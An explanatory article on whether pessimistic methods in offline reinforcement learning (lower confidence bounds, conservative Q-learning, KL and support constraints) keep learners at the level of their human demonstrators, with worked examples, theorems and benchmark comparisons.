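# Pessimism in offline reinforcement learning as a limit on surpassing human demonstrators

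## What does it mean for caution about data to limit a learner to human level?

Offline reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make decisions from a fixed record of past behavior, without trying anything out while it trains. The record often comes from people, such as drivers, doctors, game players or operators steering robots by hand. The approach appeals most where trial and error is expensive or dangerous, and Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, give healthcare and autonomous driving as examples. Most methods in the field are pessimistic, which roughly means that they give lower ratings to actions that the record rarely contains. When the record is human, this seems to pull the program toward doing what people did, which raises the worry that it can never perform much better than the people it learned from.

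### The basic terms, with a driver's log

Suppose a company has logs of commuters' trips across a city. The car's *state* at any moment is its position, its speed and the traffic around it. An *action* is a choice the driver can make in that state, such as braking or taking the left road at a fork. The *reward* is a number that the designers attach to each step, here minus one for every minute on the road, so that a shorter trip earns more. A *policy* is a rule that gives each action a probability in each state, and its *value* is the total reward it earns on average. A policy's *Q-function* gives the total reward to expect from taking a particular action in a particular state and following the policy afterwards. If the Q-function is −30 for the left road at a fork and −40 for the right road, going left saves ten minutes on average.

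Ordinary reinforcement learning estimates these numbers by driving and observing the results. Offline reinforcement learning must find the best policy it can from the log alone, a fixed set of states, actions, rewards and next states. The people in the log are the *demonstrators*. The *behavior policy* describes their choices as a group. If 90 of 100 logged drivers took the main road at some fork, the behavior policy takes it with probability 0.9, even if no individual driver ever varies their choice. *Behavior cloning*, the simplest way to use such a log, copies the recorded actions by supervised learning and ignores the reward, so it would reproduce the 90/10 split whichever road was faster.

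*Data support* is the set of state-action pairs that the data distribution gives more than zero probability, though in practice researchers often use a small threshold instead of zero. *Coverage* is the amount of data on the states and actions that a particular policy would visit, so it varies by degree and depends on the policy. If the log contains ten thousand trips on the main road and three on a farm track, both roads are in the support, but a policy that uses the track has poor coverage. An offline learner inherits its coverage from the behavior policy and cannot improve it (Steier, 2025, *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*).

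### Why picking the highest estimate goes wrong

A learner that estimates the Q-function from the log and then takes the action with the highest estimate can be misled by actions that were rarely tried. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, explain this with a single-decision problem, where the error in an action's estimated reward has variance 1/N after N recorded tries. Suppose the log holds 10,000 trips on a good road, with a true average score of 1, and one trip on each of 100 useless roads, with a true average of 0. Individual trips vary around their average with a standard deviation of 1. The estimate for the good road is accurate to about 0.01, but the estimate for each useless road comes from a single noisy trip, and the highest of those 100 estimates is about 2.5 on average. The learner will almost certainly choose a useless road, and another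 million trips on the good road would not change that.

Statisticians call this the optimizer's curse. Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, trace it to the different effects of underestimates and overestimates. Underestimates do little harm as long as at least one reasonably good option is not underestimated, but a single large overestimate of any option can ruin the choice. They add that bad policies vastly outnumber good ones in most real tasks, so a policy that looks best because of error is probably bad.

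The problem is worse in longer tasks, because the usual algorithms learn from their own estimates. To score an action at one junction, the learner adds the reward it brought to the estimated value of the best action at the next junction. If nobody took that next action, its value is a neural network's extrapolation, and the learner picks it because that value is high. The inflated value then raises the score of the earlier action. An online learner would try the action and correct the estimate, but an offline learner can't, and as Levine and colleagues explain, the error builds up over the rounds of training.

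*Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2018) reports this problem in two experiments on a simulated hopping robot. In the first, two copies of the same algorithm learned from the same data, but only one copy chose the actions that produced it. The other copy did much worse in every trial. In the second, the learner received a million steps of data from a trained expert. It soon drifted to actions the expert would not have taken, its value estimates diverged, and it failed to learn the task.

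More data of the same kind does not fix this. In *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction* (2019), Kumar, Fu and colleagues trained a standard algorithm on expert data from a simulated running task. Its actual returns were negative while its estimated values grew very large, and a larger dataset did not close the gap. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) reports that, on several Atari games, the existing algorithms did worse than the policy that generated their data.

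These are small simulated tasks, and the data came from programs. The failure also isn't universal. Levine and colleagues mention a robot that learned to grasp objects fairly well from about 500,000 logged attempts with an ordinary algorithm, and they note that a behavior policy that acts at random causes little trouble because it leaves no action untried. Human logs rarely have such broad coverage. Data from human drivers, as Che (2025) points out in *A Tutorial*, cover only what human drivers do. A learner trained on human data without caution will therefore often end up below its demonstrators, and any limit that pessimism imposes should be judged against that outcome.

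### The usual remedy

Pessimism means choosing a policy by a low estimate of its value, one that gets lower when there is less data on the policy's actions. Buckman and colleagues describe this as acting as though the world were "plausibly worse than you observed it to be". In the 101-road example, the learner might subtract three standard errors from every estimate. The good road then drops from 1 to 0.97 and the useless road with the highest estimate drops from about 2.5 to about −0.5, so the learner correctly chooses the good road. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, describe the same rule as picking the action with the highest lower confidence bound.

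A cruder version skips the error bars and charges the learner for departing from the behavior policy. For this it needs a measure of distance between two sets of probabilities, and the common choice is the *KL divergence*. For a learned policy π and a behavior policy β in some state, it is

D(π ‖ β) = Σ π(a) · ln[π(a) / β(a)],

summed over the actions a. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Take the fork where 90% of drivers use the main road and 10% the side road. A policy that splits evenly has a divergence of 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51 nats. Always taking the main road comes to 0.11 nats and always taking the side road to 2.3. A policy that gives any probability to a third road, one that no driver ever used, has infinite divergence.

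The formula depends only on proportions, so ten side-road trips out of 100 produce the same penalty as ten thousand out of 100,000, even though the larger log leaves hardly any doubt about how long the side road takes. Buckman and colleagues therefore treat closeness penalties as a special case of pessimism with a trivial measure of uncertainty. They also show that their version of the closeness penalty, if strong enough, turns the learner into a plain imitator.

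### Four things "human level" can mean

Suppose three commuters make the same trip and all pass through the same junction halfway. Ann takes 20 minutes to reach the junction and 40 minutes after it. Ben takes 45 and then 20, and Cara takes 40 and then 45. Each has made the trip thousands of times, so these figures are not in doubt. The whole trip would take 30 minutes over a bridge that none of them has ever used.

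| Level | Trip | What it would mean if pessimistic learners could get no further |
|---|---|---|
| Average demonstrator | 70 min | Training on reward adds nothing to behavior cloning |
| Best demonstrator (Ann) | 60 min | A learner can find out whom to copy, but cannot improve on that person |
| Best covered policy (Ann's first half, Ben's second) | 40 min | A learner can beat everyone in the log, using only moves that someone in the log made |
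| Optimal policy (the bridge) | 30 min | Only the task itself sets the limit |

These are different claims, and evidence for one can be evidence against another. A learner that makes the trip in 40 minutes is better than human if "human" means Ann, but it has still missed the bridge.

Much apparent disagreement in the literature comes from the choice of level. Che concludes that no algorithm can learn a policy that outperforms the behaviors in its dataset without further interaction. Jiang and Xie hold that pessimistic algorithms can compete with the best policy that the data cover, even if no demonstrator followed that policy. Whether the 40-minute trip counts as a behavior in the dataset depends on the level, because nobody drove the whole trip but every stretch of it is in the log. Che's conclusion also applies to a setting where the return of one policy carries no information about the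 return of another. That condition fails here because Ben's times after the shared junction apply to anyone who gets there.

### The penalty or the data

A learner that stops short of the optimum may do so because of its penalty or because of what the log lacks.

The log doesn't show whether the bridge is open. A second city could have exactly the same log but a closed bridge, where trying to cross turns the trip into two hours. A learner trained on that log will treat the bridge the same way in both cities, because nothing it has seen distinguishes them. If it tries the bridge, it loses badly in the second city, and if it stays away, it gives up ten minutes in the first. Dropping the penalty would only change which city it does badly in, because the learner still couldn't tell which city it was in.

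The side road example shows that a penalty can limit a learner even when the data are conclusive. Suppose the log contains enough trips to leave no doubt that the side road saves eight minutes, and the learner is penalized the equivalent of five minutes per nat of KL divergence. Always taking the side road would save 8 minutes but incur a penalty of 11.5. The best policy under that penalty takes the side road on about 35% of trips, which saves 2.8 minutes on average, compared with 0.8 for behavior cloning. The penalized learner therefore beats the average demonstrator but loses to any driver who always takes the side road, and it misses more than five minutes of savings that the log fully supports. Levine and colleagues give a starker case, in which the behavior policy is uniformly random. The data then cover every action, but a KL constraint still forces the learned policy to stay partly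 random.

Two of the theoretical papers formalize this distinction, one for uncertainty penalties and the other for policy constraints. Jin and colleagues split a learner's shortfall into a part due to estimates that are high by chance where data is thin, a part due to thin data along the optimal policy's path, and an optimization error that disappears if the learner always takes its highest-scoring action. Pessimism removes the first part, and no method can remove the second. Their algorithm subtracts a measure of uncertainty but doesn't require the policy to stay near the demonstrators, so the result does not show that a learner under a KL penalty could surpass them. Kumar and colleagues analyze learners that may choose only from a restricted set of policies. Part of their error bound measures the loss from excluding the optimal policy. This part shrinks as the set widens, while the part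 due to actions outside the data grows.

This distinction is less sharp in practice than the two-road example suggests. "No method can" is a statement about worst cases. A learner that takes a chance on the bridge will do better in some cities, and someone who knows that most bridges are open might blame caution for the cautious learner's lost ten minutes. What counts as missing data also depends on assumptions. If travel time is a simple function of features such as road length and speed limit, trips on other roads provide a good deal of information about a road that nobody took, and Jiang and Xie describe notions of coverage that account for this.

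With J for the value of a policy, the shortfall of a learned policy splits in two:

J(optimal) − J(learned) = [J(optimal) − J(best covered)] + [J(best covered) − J(learned)].

The first bracket is roughly the limit set by the data. The second contains any performance lost to the penalty, along with ordinary estimation error, and a better algorithm could recover at least some of it from the same log. Whether pessimism keeps a learner at human level depends on how large the second bracket is, and on whether the performance left after subtracting it is still above that of the average demonstrator, or of the best one.

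## How do pessimistic algorithms penalize actions that people rarely took?

How much performance a learner loses to pessimism depends on how the algorithm computes the penalty. Some algorithms subtract a margin of error from each value estimate, some train the Q-function to assign low values to unfamiliar actions, and some restrict the policy itself. All of them discourage actions that are rare in the log. They differ in how the penalty changes as the log grows, which affects whether the learner can ever come to favor an excellent action that people rarely took.

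We can see this in a bandit, a problem with a single decision. Suppose a log contains 1,000 trips between the same two places, each scored from 0 to 1 for how well it went. Drivers took route A 900 times, with an average score of 0.60. They took route B 95 times, with an average of 0.75, and route C only 5 times, with an average of 0.95. Nobody took route D. Behavior cloning copies these proportions, so its expected score is 0.9 · 0.60 + 0.095 · 0.75 + 0.005 · 0.95, or about 0.62.

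### Subtracting a margin of error

A cautious learner can score each route by a *lower confidence bound*, a value that the route's true average probably exceeds. One way to get it is Hoeffding's inequality. For n independent scores between 0 and 1, the chance that their average misses the true mean by t or more is at most 2 · exp(−2nt²). Setting this chance to 0.05 and solving for t gives the penalty:

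penalty = √( ln(2/0.05) / (2n) ) ≈ 1.36 / √n.

The learner subtracts the penalty from each average and takes the route with the highest result.

| Route | Trips | Average | Penalty | Lower bound | Lower bound with ten times the trips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| B | 95 | 0.75 | 0.14 | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| C | 5 | 0.95 | 0.61 | 0.34 | 0.76 |

With 1,000 trips, the learner picks B, which fewer than one driver in ten took. If the averages are right, it earns 0.75, compared with 0.62 for cloning. It doesn't pick C because five good trips could easily be luck. With ten times the data and the same averages, it picks C, even though C still makes up only 0.5% of the log. It switches from B to C when C has about 28 trips. The 95% confidence level applies to each route separately, but applying it to all three at once makes the penalties about 14% larger and changes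 neither choice.

Route D has no trips, so its penalty is infinite. The learner can only use 0, the lowest possible average, as D's lower bound, and it will never choose D while any other route has a positive lower bound. More trips on A, B and C would not change this, as with the bridge in the earlier example.

For tasks with several steps, Jin and colleagues apply the same idea in an algorithm they call *pessimistic value iteration*. It starts at the last step and works backward. For every state and action it computes

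Q(state, action) = estimated reward − penalty + estimated value of the next state,

and it takes the highest Q in a state as that state's value, which feeds into the step before. It also clips each Q so that it stays between zero and the most that the remaining steps could bring. The penalty has to meet one condition: with high probability, it must be at least as large as the error in the estimated reward and next value, for all states and actions at once. Algorithms that learn by trial and error often add a bonus of this kind to make a learner try unfamiliar actions. Jin and colleagues turn the bonus into a penalty by flipping its sign.

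An action's value includes the value of the state it leads to, so a pessimistic learner can avoid a common action when only rare actions follow it. Suppose a driver can go to P for a reward of 0.20 or to Q for 0.40. Both moves are common, and each has a penalty of 0.05. From P, the driver can take a common road with a reward of 0.70 and a penalty of 0.05, or a rare road with a reward of 0.95 and a penalty of 0.60. The only road from Q is rare, with a reward of 0.90 and a penalty of 0.60. Without penalties, going to Q is better, with a total of 1.30 against 1.15. With penalties, P is worth 0.65 and Q is worth 0.30, so going to P scores 0.20 − 0.05 + 0.65 = 0.80 and going to Q scores 0.40 − 0.05 + 0.30 = 0.65. The learner therefore goes to P and takes the common road.

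The penalty doesn't have to depend on a simple count. Jin and colleagues work out a case in which a list of features φ, such as a road's length and speed limit, determines rewards and transitions through a linear formula. The penalty is then

c · √( φᵀ Λ⁻¹ φ ),

where c sets the overall caution and Λ is the sum of φφᵀ over the log plus the identity matrix. If every state-action pair has a feature of its own, this reduces to c/√(N + 1), where N is the number of times the pair occurs, and the penalty has much the same form as in the bandit. If roads share features, trips on similar roads also reduce the penalty on a road that nobody took. A learner could then choose route D, provided the linear formula is right.

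Neural networks make this harder because nobody has a dependable way to put an error bar on each of their estimates. According to Jiang and Xie, a common shortcut treats the network's last layer as φ, but this breaks the theoretical guarantee. They also describe a variant that needs no per-action error bars. It keeps every Q-function that fits the logged data within some tolerance, and rates each policy by the lowest value any of these functions gives it. Finding the policy with the highest rating requires a minimization inside a maximization, which is difficult to tune with neural networks.

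### Training the Q-function to come out low

In 2020, Kumar, Zhou and colleagues, in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a method that does without error bars. They noted that methods based on uncertainty estimates had generally not performed well in offline reinforcement learning, because the estimates have to be very accurate. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) instead adds a term to the loss that trains the Q-function:

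loss = α · ( average Q on actions the learner favors − average Q on actions in the log ) + ½ · average of ( Q − target )².

The squared term is the usual Q-learning error, whose target is the recorded reward plus the estimated value of what comes next. The term with α lowers Q-values for the actions that currently look best and raises them for the actions that people took. If an action looks good only because the network extrapolated badly, this term lowers its value, and no logged examples of the action raise it again. In one common version, the average over favored actions becomes ln Σ exp Q(a), a smooth approximation of the maximum.

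The effect on a single Q-value has a simple form. Write π(a) for the probability that the learner takes action a and π₀(a) for the behavior policy's probability (the letter β, which stood for the behavior policy earlier, will be needed for something else). If the Q-function can take any shape, one round of training gives

Q(a) = target − α · ( π(a)/π₀(a) − 1 ).

The penalty depends on how many times more often the learner takes an action than people did. A learner that always takes route C does so 200 times as often as the drivers, so its penalty is 199α. The penalty for always taking B is about 9.5α. C is better by 0.20, so a learner choosing between always taking B and always taking C picks C only if α is below about 0.001. Ten times as many trips would not change the ratio of 200 or this threshold.

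The penalty is negative for actions that the learner takes less often than people did, so the Q-values of those actions can end up too high. With a large enough α, CQL still keeps its estimate of the policy's average value below the true value. On three datasets from a simulated hopping robot, Kumar and colleagues found that CQL's predicted values were about 43, 11 and 7 below the actual returns. A standard alternative, which trains two Q-networks and uses the lower estimate, overestimated the returns by at least 3.7 million.

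CQL puts no explicit constraint on the policy. But Kumar and colleagues proved that maximizing these lowered values is the same as maximizing the return estimated from the log minus a multiple of

Σ π(a) · ( π(a)/π₀(a) − 1 ),

averaged over the states the policy visits. This sum is zero for a policy that copies the demonstrators exactly and grows as the policy departs from them. Statisticians know it as the chi-squared divergence. CQL therefore has much the same effect as an explicit charge for leaving the behavior policy, although its authors presented it as a way to get cautious value estimates.

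Kumar and colleagues show that the penalty weight α needed for the guarantee falls toward zero as data accumulates, but the formula does not lower α automatically. In their experiments, they set α to constants for the locomotion tasks and Atari games and used an automatic tuning rule elsewhere.

### Charging for distance from the behavior policy

Other algorithms charge the policy directly for its KL divergence from the behavior policy. The learner maximizes

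Σ π(a) · r(a) − β · D(π ‖ π₀),

where r(a) is the reward for action a and β is the price per nat, in units of reward. In tasks with several steps, Q(a) takes the place of r(a).

The best policy under this penalty has an exact formula, which takes only a few lines to derive. Define

π*(a) = π₀(a) · exp( r(a)/β ) / Z, with Z = Σ π₀(a) · exp( r(a)/β ),

where dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(a) = β · ln( π*(a)/π₀(a) ) + β · ln Z. Put this in place of r(a) in the objective, and the terms with π₀ cancel, which leaves

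β · ln Z − β · D(π ‖ π*).

The policy π affects only the second part. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when its two distributions are the same, so the maximum is at π = π*. The optimal probability of an action is therefore proportional to its reference probability times exp(reward/β). This formula gives the 35% share for the side road in the earlier example.

Suppose the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and the behavior policy succeeds once in 10,000 attempts. The formula multiplies the odds of success by exp(1/β). At β = 0.1 this factor is about 22,000, which raises the probability of success from 0.0001 to about 0.69. At β = 0.2 it is about 148, which raises the probability to only about 0.015. Doubling β matters so much because it doubles the penalty for moving away from the behavior policy. A policy that always succeeds diverges from the behavior policy by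 ln(10,000), or about 9.2 nats. The penalty for that divergence is 0.92 at β = 0.1, a little less than the reward of 1, but 1.84 at β = 0.2. If the behavior policy never succeeds, the probability of success stays at zero however large the factor is.

The formula does not account for how reliable the reward estimate is. If the apparent success was a recording error that occurred once in 10,000 attempts, a learner with β = 0.1 will still repeat the action in 69% of its attempts. A learner using a lower confidence bound would have rejected it. Jiang and Xie call the logarithm a very weak regularizer because it lets the ratio π/π₀ grow exponentially, and in this example the probability rises almost 7,000-fold. The chi-squared divergence behind CQL penalizes rare actions much more heavily. With the same weight of 0.1, it would let the probability rise only about sixfold. A KL penalty can therefore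 be too weak where an estimate is wrong and too strong where a rare action really is better, and developers meet both problems when they use KL penalties to train language models.

A learner can use both kinds of caution. Chatterjee (2026), in *Bayesian Conservative Policy Optimization (BCPO)*, computes a lower bound for each Q-value and then subtracts a penalty for KL divergence from π₀, an estimate of the behavior policy. Without an optional limit on the size of each update, the resulting policy is proportional to π₀(a) · exp(lower bound/β). This deals with the recording error, because an action with one trial has a low lower bound. As the log grows, the lower bounds rise toward the true values, but the KL penalty stays equally strong unless someone reduces β.

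### What changes with unlimited data

Mao, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Neighborhood-Constrained Q Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, sort the field's restrictions partly by what they compare. A *density constraint* limits how far the learner's probabilities may be from the behavior policy's, by KL divergence or a similar measure, and they count CQL among these. A *support constraint* only requires the learner's actions to be among those that people took with a probability above some threshold. Within that set the learner may take any action as often as it likes. (A third kind, the *sample constraint*, computes its targets only from actions that are in the log.)

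The following results for the bandit assume that the recorded averages are the true ones and stay the same in the larger log.

| Rule | Score with 1,000 trips | Score with 10,000 trips |
|---|---|---|
| Behavior cloning | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Chi-squared penalty, weight 0.1 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| KL penalty, weight 0.1 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Highest lower confidence bound | 0.75 (route B) | 0.95 (route C) |
| Highest average among routes with a share above 0.1% | 0.95 (route C) | 0.95 (route C) |

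The learner with the KL penalty takes A on 60% of its trips, B on 29% and C on 11%. It would do the same if the data covered a billion trips, since the KL divergence depends only on proportions. A density constraint of fixed strength therefore keeps a policy human-like no matter how much evidence there is that people usually choose badly. But the uncertainty penalty shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so it eventually stops mattering for any route that people keep taking, even if they rarely take it.

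Mao and colleagues prove a general version of this for tasks with many steps. Let R be the largest possible reward per step, and let γ be the discount factor, by which a reward loses value for every step of delay. If the KL divergence from the behavior policy is at most 2ε in every state, then

value of π ≤ value of π₀ + 2R√ε / (1 − γ)².

The bound starts from the average demonstrator's value and does not include the dataset's size. It is very loose. For example, with R = 1 and γ = 0.9, no policy can earn more than 10 in total, and the bound falls below 10 only if the divergence is under 0.005 nats, when the learner is practically imitating the demonstrators. The bound is more useful for identifying the relevant quantities than for predicting how well a particular learner will do.

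*DexDICE* (Seo, Shyn and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on an 11 × 11 grid with unsafe zones between the start and the goal, using exact calculations as if the data were unlimited. The setting is imitation learning without rewards. The learner tries to match a fast demonstrator who may cross the unsafe zones, while a constraint ties it to a second demonstrator who is safe but may be slow. The study varied how slow the safe demonstrator was and averaged the results over 50 random layouts. With a density penalty, the learner became slow when the safe demonstrator was slow, even at the best of the penalty weights tried, from 0.01 to 100, whereas with a support constraint it reached the goal quickly and safely however slow the safe demonstrator was. But both demonstrators were computed policies rather than people, and the exact calculation gave the learner something close to the true support,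 which a real learner has to estimate.

The bandit shows why a support constraint isn't enough by itself. The rule in the last row of the table picks C after only five trips. If those trips were lucky and C's true average is 0.5, the rule earns less than behavior cloning. Raising the threshold to 1% avoids that mistake, but it also excludes C however large the log becomes. A threshold low enough to let a learner adopt rare actions also exposes it to noise in the estimates of those actions.

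The support is also hard to find. In a bandit, the learner can simply count which actions people took. But a driver or a robot almost never meets exactly the same state twice, so the learner has to train a separate model to estimate which actions people might have taken there. Mao and colleagues consider the accuracy of this model the main limit on support methods, because real behavior is high-dimensional and often splits into several distinct habits. *Policy Constraint by Only Support Constraint for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) estimates the support with a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, and then penalizes only the probability that the learner assigns to actions outside it. The method is motivated by cases like route C, where good actions are rare and common ones are poor, so density constraints keep the learner choosing the common ones.

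A KL-type penalty can also act like a support constraint if its reference policy is updated each round. *PIQL* (2025) discusses methods that imitate the logged actions but give more weight to better ones. The weights are always positive, so an action with zero probability stays at zero and no other action disappears. If each round starts from the policy that the last round produced, the policy can move a long way without leaving the support. In the example with one success in 10,000, one round at β = 0.2 raises the success probability to 0.015, a second raises it to 0.69, and a third raises it to more than 0.99. A KL penalty keeps a policy human-like because the reference stays fixed. A moving reference permanently rules out only the actions with zero probability, but it also removes the protection that a fixed reference gives against bad estimates.

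### Narrow hallways and wide rooms

Human behavior varies more in some situations than in others. Nearly all drivers stop at a red light, but they merge onto a highway in many different ways, some of them hesitant or dangerous. In *Offline RL with Realistic Datasets*, Singh, Kumar and colleagues (2022) used the statistical term "heteroskedastic" for data with this uneven variability. They argued that a density constraint handles such data badly because the constraint is equally strong in every situation.

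The researchers illustrated this with a maze of 24 × 16 cells in which narrow hallways connect wide rooms. In the hallways, where a wrong move hits a wall, the recorded behavior always headed for the goal. In the rooms, it mixed random moves with moves away from the goal. The researchers trained CQL and advantage-weighted regression, a form of weighted cloning, at a range of constraint strengths, and neither reached the goal at any strength. With strong constraints, the learners copied the aimless behavior in the rooms, and with weak ones, they ran into the hallway walls.

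Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose that in a room, the good move has probability 0.05 in the log and is 0.2 better than the rest. In a hallway, a move into the wall has probability 0.01, but an estimation error makes it look 0.3 better than the rest. With a KL penalty at β = 0.04, the learner makes the good move in the room 89% of the time but drives into the wall in the hallway 95% of the time. At β = 0.2, it hits the wall only 4% of the time but makes the good move only about one time in eight. No single β works well in both places.

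Singh and colleagues changed CQL so that the strength of the constraint could vary from state to state. Ordinary CQL raises the Q-values of all the actions people took, including bad ones. The new version, CQL (ReDS), also trains a distribution to find actions that are common in the log but score poorly, and lowers their Q-values too. In a room, this cancels much of the pull toward aimless moves. In a hallway, where people did only one thing, there are no common bad actions to find, so the constraint keeps its full strength. CQL (ReDS) completed the maze 80% of the time.

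They then compared the two versions on larger tasks.

| Task | CQL | CQL (ReDS) |
|---|---|---|
| Medium ant maze, noisy data | 55 | 73 |
| Medium ant maze, biased data | 73 | 74 |
| Large ant maze, noisy data | 42 | 53 |
| Large ant maze, biased data | 50 | 45 |
| Robot arm, pick and place | 6.5 | 15.1 |
| Robot arm, easy sorting | 31.2 | 31.4 |
| Robot arm, hard sorting | 6.1 | 23.1 |

In the ant mazes, a simulated four-legged robot must walk to a goal. The "noisy" data vary more in some parts of the maze than in others, and the "biased" data favor certain directions in certain places. The gains were largest where the researchers measured the most uneven variability, which fits their argument. The change made no difference in the easy sorting task, where variability was much more even. CQL (ReDS) also did better overall on ten Atari games with data from a mixture of two or five policies.

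The evidence has several weaknesses. Programs generated all the data, so the comparison with human drivers is only an analogy. The maze results average only three training runs, and the researchers picked the best version of each learner by testing it in the task, which a purely offline learner couldn't do. Two older methods that Singh and colleagues also class as support constraints scored 0 on all four ant-maze datasets. This suggests that how an algorithm implements a support constraint matters at least as much as whether it uses one.

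Before 2022, experiments on standard benchmarks suggested that support constraints were unnecessary, because algorithms with density constraints did well. Singh and colleagues attributed this to the benchmarks, whose data came from policies with about the same variability everywhere. By their own measure, the unevenness in variability in the standard ant-maze datasets was a small fraction of that in their new ones.

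Mao and colleagues reported more mixed results in 2025. On 15 standard locomotion datasets, where 100 points per dataset is roughly expert level, CQL scored 1,010 in total, while two support methods, SPOT and BEAR, scored 1,140 and 582. On six ant mazes, SPOT again beat CQL, 360 to 218, but implicit Q-learning, which uses a sample constraint, scored 392. Their own method, one of several newer attempts to loosen the constraint, had the highest total on both sets. It searches a small neighborhood around each recorded action and needs no model of the behavior policy. When they mixed expert and random data in different proportions, its advantage over CQL and the others grew as the expert share fell. This fits the argument against density constraints, which is that staying close to the average behavior in a log hurts a learner more when that behavior is worse.

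## How far above the demonstrators do the theorems let a policy go?

The main theorems compare a pessimistic learner with the best covered policy, which can be much better than anyone in the log. The core argument takes three lines. Suppose a learner computes a lower bound L(π) on the value J(π) of every policy it considers, then picks the policy π̂ with the highest bound. If all the bounds hold, then for any other policy π in the set:

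1. J(π̂) ≥ L(π̂), because the bound for π̂ holds.
2. L(π̂) ≥ L(π), because π̂ has the highest bound.
3. Therefore J(π) − J(π̂) ≤ J(π) − L(π).

Compared with π, the learner loses at most the amount by which L underestimates π's value. If L is an estimate minus a valid margin of error, this loss is at most twice the margin for π. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, call the inequality a folklore result and note that it applies to any data-driven choice, whatever the structure of the problem.

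The comparison policy can be one that nobody followed. Suppose the time estimate for each half of the commuters' trip is off by at most one minute. Ann's first half followed by Ben's second has an estimated time of 40 minutes, so it takes at most 42. The trip the learner picks has an upper bound at least as low, so it also takes at most 42 minutes, which is at least 18 minutes faster than Ann's. Cara's slow trips don't affect this guarantee, although they raise the demonstrators' average time.

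Jin and colleagues prove a version for tasks with many steps. Their learner falls short of the optimal policy by at most twice the sum of the penalties along the optimal policy's path. If actions have predictable results, each penalty shrinks with the square root of the number of times the log contains the optimal action at that step. They point out that this lets a learner outperform its demonstrator. A poor action that appears often in the log lowers the demonstrator's score but doesn't enter the bound.

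A learner that maximizes plain estimates has a much weaker guarantee, because Jiang and Xie show that its bound depends on the worst-covered policy among all those it considers. If a driver chooses between two roads at each of 20 junctions and the roads never rejoin, there are over a million routes, so at least one must make up less than a millionth of any log. With pessimism, the bound depends instead on how well the log covers the route we want to compare against.

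The three lines also apply to a fixed KL penalty, since an accurate estimate minus the penalty is still a valid lower bound. But this penalty doesn't shrink as the log grows. At the fork, where the penalty was five minutes per nat, the learner is guaranteed only to come within 11.5 minutes of always taking the side road, however large the log is. Buckman and colleagues predicted this difference between closeness and uncertainty penalties, and their gridworld experiments, with up to 200,000 recorded steps, matched the prediction.

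### When is an improvement over the demonstrators certain?

The comparison policy can also be the behavior policy. Its value is easy to estimate because it produced every trip in the log. In the earlier example with routes A, B and C, the average score over the whole log was about 0.62. Suppose we widen the margins so that, with 95% probability, the bounds for the three routes and for this average all hold at once.

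With 1,000 trips, the learner picks route B, whose lower bound is 0.59, while the average demonstrator could score as high as 0.67. B is probably an improvement, since its estimate is 0.75, but the bounds guarantee only that the learner will be at most 0.08 worse. With 10,000 trips and the same averages, the learner picks route C, whose lower bound is 0.72. The average demonstrator scores at most 0.63, so the learner is at least 0.09 better.

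This gives a simple rule, which is to replace existing practice only if the new policy's lower bound exceeds the old policy's upper bound. Steier also recommends estimating coverage before deploying an offline policy and holding off if coverage is poor. The rule requires reliable bounds, and as the previous section explained, nobody has dependable ones for neural networks.

### How much data does it take?

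Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, express the answer through the *concentrability coefficient*. For a policy π, let d(s, a) be the share of its time that it spends taking action a in state s, with later steps discounted. Let μ(s, a) be the share of the log with that state and action. Then

C(π) = the largest value of d(s, a) / μ(s, a) over all states and actions,

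and C* is this number for the optimal policy. For a single decision, it is one divided by the best action's share of the log. Route C makes up 0.5% of the trips, so it has a coefficient of 200, and route B has one of about 10.5. A route that nobody took has an infinite coefficient. If the three commuters contributed equal numbers of trips, Ann's first half followed by Ben's second has a coefficient of only 3, because a third of the drivers took each part.

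The table gives the worst-case shortfall, omitting constants and logarithms, that Rashidinejad and colleagues prove for a learner that maximizes a lower confidence bound. N is the number of samples, S the number of states and γ the discount factor.

| Problem | Shortfall | Can another method do better in the worst case? |
|---|---|---|
| One decision, best action in half the log or less | √(C*/N) | No |
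| One decision, best action in more than half the log | √(C*/N) | Yes, by copying the most common action |
| One decision in each of two or more states | √(S(C* − 1)/N) + S/N | No |
| Many steps, C* within 1/N of 1 | S / ((1 − γ)⁴N) | Only by a factor that depends on γ |
| Many steps, C* of 1.1 or more | √(SC* / ((1 − γ)⁵N)) | Only by a factor that depends on γ |

When the problem has many steps and C* falls between those two ranges, their upper and lower bounds don't match. They conjecture that the pessimistic learner is optimal there too.

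In the first row, N/C* is the number of times the log contains the best action, so √(C*/N) is one over the square root of that number, much like the penalties in the bandit example. To halve the shortfall, the learner needs four times as much data.

Near expert data, where C* is close to 1, halving the expected loss takes only twice as much data. When the log contains almost nothing but optimal actions, the learner rarely has to compare two noisy averages, and it goes wrong mainly in states missing from the log. A state that comes up with probability p is missing from N samples with probability (1 − p)^N, so it adds at most p(1 − p)^N to the expected loss. This is never more than about 0.37/N, because common states are almost certainly in the log and rare ones seldom come up. Summing over S states gives a bound proportional to S/N.

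With 100 states and a million samples, the formula in the third row gives 0.0001 at C* = 1, about 0.01 at C* = 2 and about 0.03 at C* = 11. The formula omits constants, so only the relative sizes of these values mean much.

These rates connect imitation learning and offline reinforcement learning, which usually assume different data. Imitation learning works well on expert data, where behavior cloning also has an error of about 1/N. Ordinary offline reinforcement learning assumes that the data cover every action. Real logs are somewhere in between, and practitioners often don't know where. The pessimistic learner gets the fast rate on expert data and the slower one elsewhere, without taking C* as an input.

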